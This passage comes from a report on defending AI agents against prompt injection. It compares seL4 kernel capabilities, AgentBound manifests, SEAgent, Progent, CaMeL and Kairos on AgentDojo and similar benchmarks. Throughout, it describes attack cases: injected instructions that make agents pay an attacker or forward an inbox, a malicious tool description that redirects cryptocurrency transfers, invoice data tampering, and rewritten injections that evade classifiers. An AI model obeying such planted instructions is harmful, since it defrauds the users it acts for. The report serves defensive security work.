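*Taming AI Agents with seL4* tests both attackers on the AgentDojo benchmark. AgentDojo gives an agent a task in a simulated world, such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data that the agent's tools return. The benchmark checks whether the agent finished the task and whether the attack succeeded. Alhindi used two of the benchmark's four suites, banking and Slack (a workplace chat service), with 37 ordinary tasks and 249 cases that include an attack. All the agents used GPT-4o mini, and each set-up ran three times.

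Alhindi moved only the agent into an seL4 protection domain and left AgentDojo's simulated world on the host computer, so that the results would be comparable with the ordinary benchmark. As in the accounts office example, the agent had a separate channel for each function it was allowed to call, and the kernel refused any other call. For a permitted call, a small proxy program returned a signed ticket naming the function and the agent. The host checked the ticket and ran the function once.

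For each task, the narrow set-up gave the agent channels only for the functions that AgentDojo's reference solution uses. The model's prompt still listed every function, so it was the same in both seL4 set-ups.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo without seL4 | 52% | 46% |
| seL4, every function granted | 48% | 46% |
| seL4, only the functions the task needs | 7% | 43% |

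Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself, and Alhindi attributes the gap between the 52 and 48 percent attack success rates to variation in the model's answers. Narrowing the grants cut the number of runs with a successful attack from 358 of 747 to 52 runs. The models tried to call functions outside their grants 2,095 times, and the kernel blocked every call.

Refusals account for most of the reduction. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded with every function granted, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call that the attack needed. Another 90 failed without such a refusal, for example because the model didn't follow the instruction that time. The remaining 35 succeeded again, and 17 attacks that had failed before now succeeded. All 52 successful attacks used only functions that the user's task needed. In about half of them, the agent had `send_money` to pay a bill and used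 it to pay the attacker.

Without an attack, the agents completed 68 percent of tasks with every function granted and 58 percent with narrow grants. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.267), but a test on only 37 tasks could easily miss a real loss. A likely cause of the drop is that the model sometimes chose a function it could see but not use. Hiding those functions might recover some of the tasks.

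To imitate a code attacker, Alhindi replaced the model with a script in the same protection domain. The script did the user's task and then made every call the attacker's goal required. With every function granted, it succeeded in 248 of the 249 cases. With narrow grants, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks, or 73 percent. The other 67 needed only functions that the grants allowed.

The script measures the grants better than the text attack does because it doesn't have to fool the model. It succeeded in 27 percent of cases, while the text attack succeeded in 7 percent of runs, so part of the protection against the text attacker came from GPT-4o mini failing to carry out the attack. A better-worded email could succeed more often, but probably not much more often than the script, because the kernel would refuse the same calls.

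### What the experiment shows about tables

Both seL4 set-ups used capabilities and differed only in the number of functions the agent could use. The fall from 48 to 7 percent is therefore a comparison of broad and narrow permissions, not evidence that capabilities work better than a permission table. A correct table with the same narrow entries, kept outside the agent's process, should refuse the same calls. Alhindi did not test one, but nothing in the results depends on how the system stores the permissions.

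Where the check runs matters more against an attacker who can run code. A table in the agent's own process, as in the AIOS server, would probably stop few of the 181 attacks that the kernel blocked, because the attacker's script could bypass it. A table in a separate process would work as long as the operating system kept the agent out of that process, but on Linux that means trusting a far larger kernel than seL4.

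Kernel capabilities therefore add enforcement that holds even when the agent's code is hostile, and they require trusting less code. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because its script made forbidden calls but never attacked the kernel, the proxy or the host. The claim that hostile code cannot get around the check is based on seL4's design and proofs, and the proofs don't cover the prototype's configuration.

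The grants were also a best case, because whoever writes a reference solution already knows what the task requires, but the firm has to set its payments agent's permissions before the day's requests arrive. If the agent handles bills, refunds and salaries, it will have the functions for all three during every task, so more attacks will fit within its permissions.

### Newer models and better attacks

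GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones resist these attacks much better. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested its Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

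Text attacks are a poor test of permissions when the model itself resists them. Claude Haiku 4.5 resists 99.7 percent of the standard attacks on its own, so a defence that did nothing would seem to stop that many. A firm needs a script like Alhindi's to measure what its permissions stop.

Fixed attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds, with no feedback except whether each version worked. PIGuard, a classifier trained to detect injections, blocked every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini but let through 28.0 percent of the rewritten ones.

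Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, agrees that training has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated one would fail. This is a good reason to keep permissions narrow even with a resistant model, since even a successful injection can't make the research agent use a bank account it has no access to.

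### Permission manifests for tool servers

An attacker may also control a tool. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are often programs by outside developers that run with all of the user's permissions. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives each server a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access it needs, such as reading files or connecting to the network. Most of the manifest's vocabulary comes from Android's app permissions. Before a server starts, the user approves the specific resources it can use, such as one folder or one web address. The server then runs in a Docker container that blocks access to everything else.

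Bühler and colleagues call a manifest's entries capabilities, but a manifest is a row in a permission table that denies anything not listed. One malicious server in their tests claimed to provide Google Maps but swapped in the attacker's address. The attack failed because the container allowed connections only to the real service.

A language model can draft the manifests from a server's code. Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9 percent of the drafts were correct, but this figure is based on only 21 developers who reached a verdict, 17 of whom accepted the draft. The team had sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers, and 74 percent never answered.

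They also compared the drafts with manifests that two of them wrote by hand for 48 servers. The two versions agreed on 787 of 816 entries, or about 96 percent. This figure overstates how good the drafts were, because most servers need only a few kinds of access and most of the agreement was on what to leave out. Only 28 of the 48 drafts matched completely. Most errors were missing permissions, which are safer than extra ones under default deny.

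The container added 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.29 on a Linux machine. Servers also took roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer to start, which matters little if they run for a whole session.

AgentBound stopped two of four malicious servers that Bühler and colleagues took from a public collection. One of the two it did not stop supplied the time, but its description included an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The model would make those transfers through a different, non-malicious server, so no program exceeded its manifest. The other was open to SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, and it needed database access to work.

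The container also installs a server's package before it restricts the network, so a malicious package that runs code during installation might be able to send data out first. AgentBound protects existing tools with little effort, but even if that gap were closed, the firm would have to trust Docker and the Linux kernel, which is much more code than it has to trust with seL4.

### SEAgent's rules about paths

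SEAgent, the framework from Ji and colleagues that checks the path leading to each tool call, uses mandatory access control, meaning the system enforces central rules that agents cannot change. The rules refer to labels instead of individual agents. Each tool has five labels: what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether its output is private. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change made after reading unfiltered outside data. If the firm's research agent read a web page and then sent a message that led to a payment, SEAgent would block the payment.

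On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.1 percent of cases against an unprotected agent and in none against SEAgent. But Ji and colleagues don't report how many of AgentDojo's tasks the protected agent completed, and a system that blocked every sensitive call would also score zero. They measured usefulness on other benchmarks, and on one of them agents made the right tool calls 68.3 percent of the time with SEAgent and its memory component, and 73.0 percent without.

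SEAgent can follow an attack through several agents, which AgentBound's manifests cannot do. But SEAgent allows actions by default, so a wrong label can let an attack through. That mistake is harder to notice than a line missing from a manifest, which breaks a tool.

### Progent's rules on arguments

Alhindi's narrow grants did not restrict a function's arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with rules that cover both a tool's name and its arguments. A rule might allow `send_money` only if the recipient is a particular supplier. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it.

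A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed:

1. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading mail and posting to Slack, and these need approval because they widen the agent's permissions.
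3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the Slack rule to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

An attacker might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, to compare the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change is safe to apply automatically only if

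A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

PunkGo's check on child agents lacks this full comparison. Anything wider needs approval, which can come from a person or a fixed setting, as the firm chooses.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent while keeping the agent about as useful. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every rule change to imitate a careless user, so the low rate came from the rules the model wrote, and the solver had no influence on it. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the changes widened the agent's permissions, so a reviewer would have few requests to answer.

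The solver only checks whether new rules are wider than the original ones, which may themselves be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of Progent on this point, noting that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Suppose the firm asks its payments agent to pay the bill in a certain file. The request doesn't include the supplier's account, so the rule has to take it from the file, and an attacker who can edit the file can choose the account.

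Ma and colleagues found that attacks work best when the user leaves the choice of action to outside text, as Alice does with her to-do list. On an unprotected agent using GPT-4o mini, the standard attack succeeded in 87.5 percent of such tasks and in at most 63.9 percent of tasks where the user had specified the action. With Progent, attacks succeeded in at most 11 percent of each kind of task, even when they were rewritten. One reason is that Progent allowed the agent only to read for many open-ended requests, which also stops the agent from doing the tasks on her list.

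### Tracking where a value came from

CaMeL, the defence in which one model plans from the user's request and another reads untrusted text, also records where each value came from. A rule can use this record to block a payment whose recipient came from an email, even if the agent is allowed to make payments and the account number looks normal. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends using CaMeL alongside a sandbox. A sandbox that lets an agent send email cannot distinguish a normal message from one containing stolen data, but a check on the data's origin may be able to.

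CaMeL stops almost every attack on AgentDojo, but it also blocks much of the agent's ordinary work. Hempel and colleagues ran several defences in the same test environment, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model and nobody available to approve blocked actions.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
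| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another rival system, reports a similar result for CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent's 11.5 percent is much worse than the 1.0 percent its developers measured with a different model and set-up, so published figures may not carry over to the firm's own agents.

Kairos did best overall in a comparison run by its developers. It allows an action at once if the values involved come from trusted sources. It holds back doubtful actions while the agent continues, and a language model later decides whether to release them. When Hempel and colleagues made it refuse all doubtful actions instead, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks. The language model can make mistakes. When an attacker rewrote the injections to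 get past Kairos, 8.8 percent succeeded, mainly in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow a document.

Open-ended work, where agents discover what to do as they go, is harder still. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such work, an unprotected agent completed 53.3 percent of ordinary tasks, an agent with Kairos 51.7 percent, and one with Progent 6.7 percent. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out because it sets its plan before the task begins.

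An attacker can also plant false data without giving the agent any instructions, for example by changing an account number on an invoice. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that 23.1 percent of such attacks got past CaMeL's normal mode. None got past its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, but according to the paper, complete policies are hard to write for real systems.

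Most of these tests involve a single agent. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a team of seven agents, where it stopped more than 95 percent of the attacks that had succeeded without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to teams and provides a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, which would be closer to the firm's situation than the single-agent tests.

Checks on arguments and data flow can work with either design. A permission table can store a condition next to each function. For seL4, Alhindi suggests putting the check in a trusted program that no agent can bypass. In both cases, the check needs as much protection from the agent's code as the basic permissions do.

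### Six tests to run

The firm can test its own system by replacing the model with a script. Before each forbidden request, the script should send a similar permitted one, because a system that refused everything would otherwise pass. The tester should then check the file or account directly, since an error message doesn't prove that the request had no effect.

| Test | What the script does | Correct result |
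|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | The mail agent asks to read the ledger, for which it has no grant. | The system refuses and logs the attempt. |
| Unknown agent | An agent that the firm never registered asks for the research notes. | The system refuses cleanly, without an error that other code might ignore. |
| Forged identity | The research agent puts the payments agent's name in a request, or presents an altered token. | The system ignores the name, rejects the token and refuses the request. |
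| Over-broad child grant | An agent that may change `workspace/docs/*` gives a helper `workspace/docs/**`. | The system rejects the grant, or the helper still cannot change files in subfolders. |
| Revoked grant | The firm revokes a grant while a helper has a copy and another request is waiting for approval. | The helper's next request fails, and so does the waiting one. |
| Harmful argument | The payments agent calls its permitted payment function with an account that is not on file. | A rule on arguments or data flow refuses the payment. Permission to call the function is not enough. |
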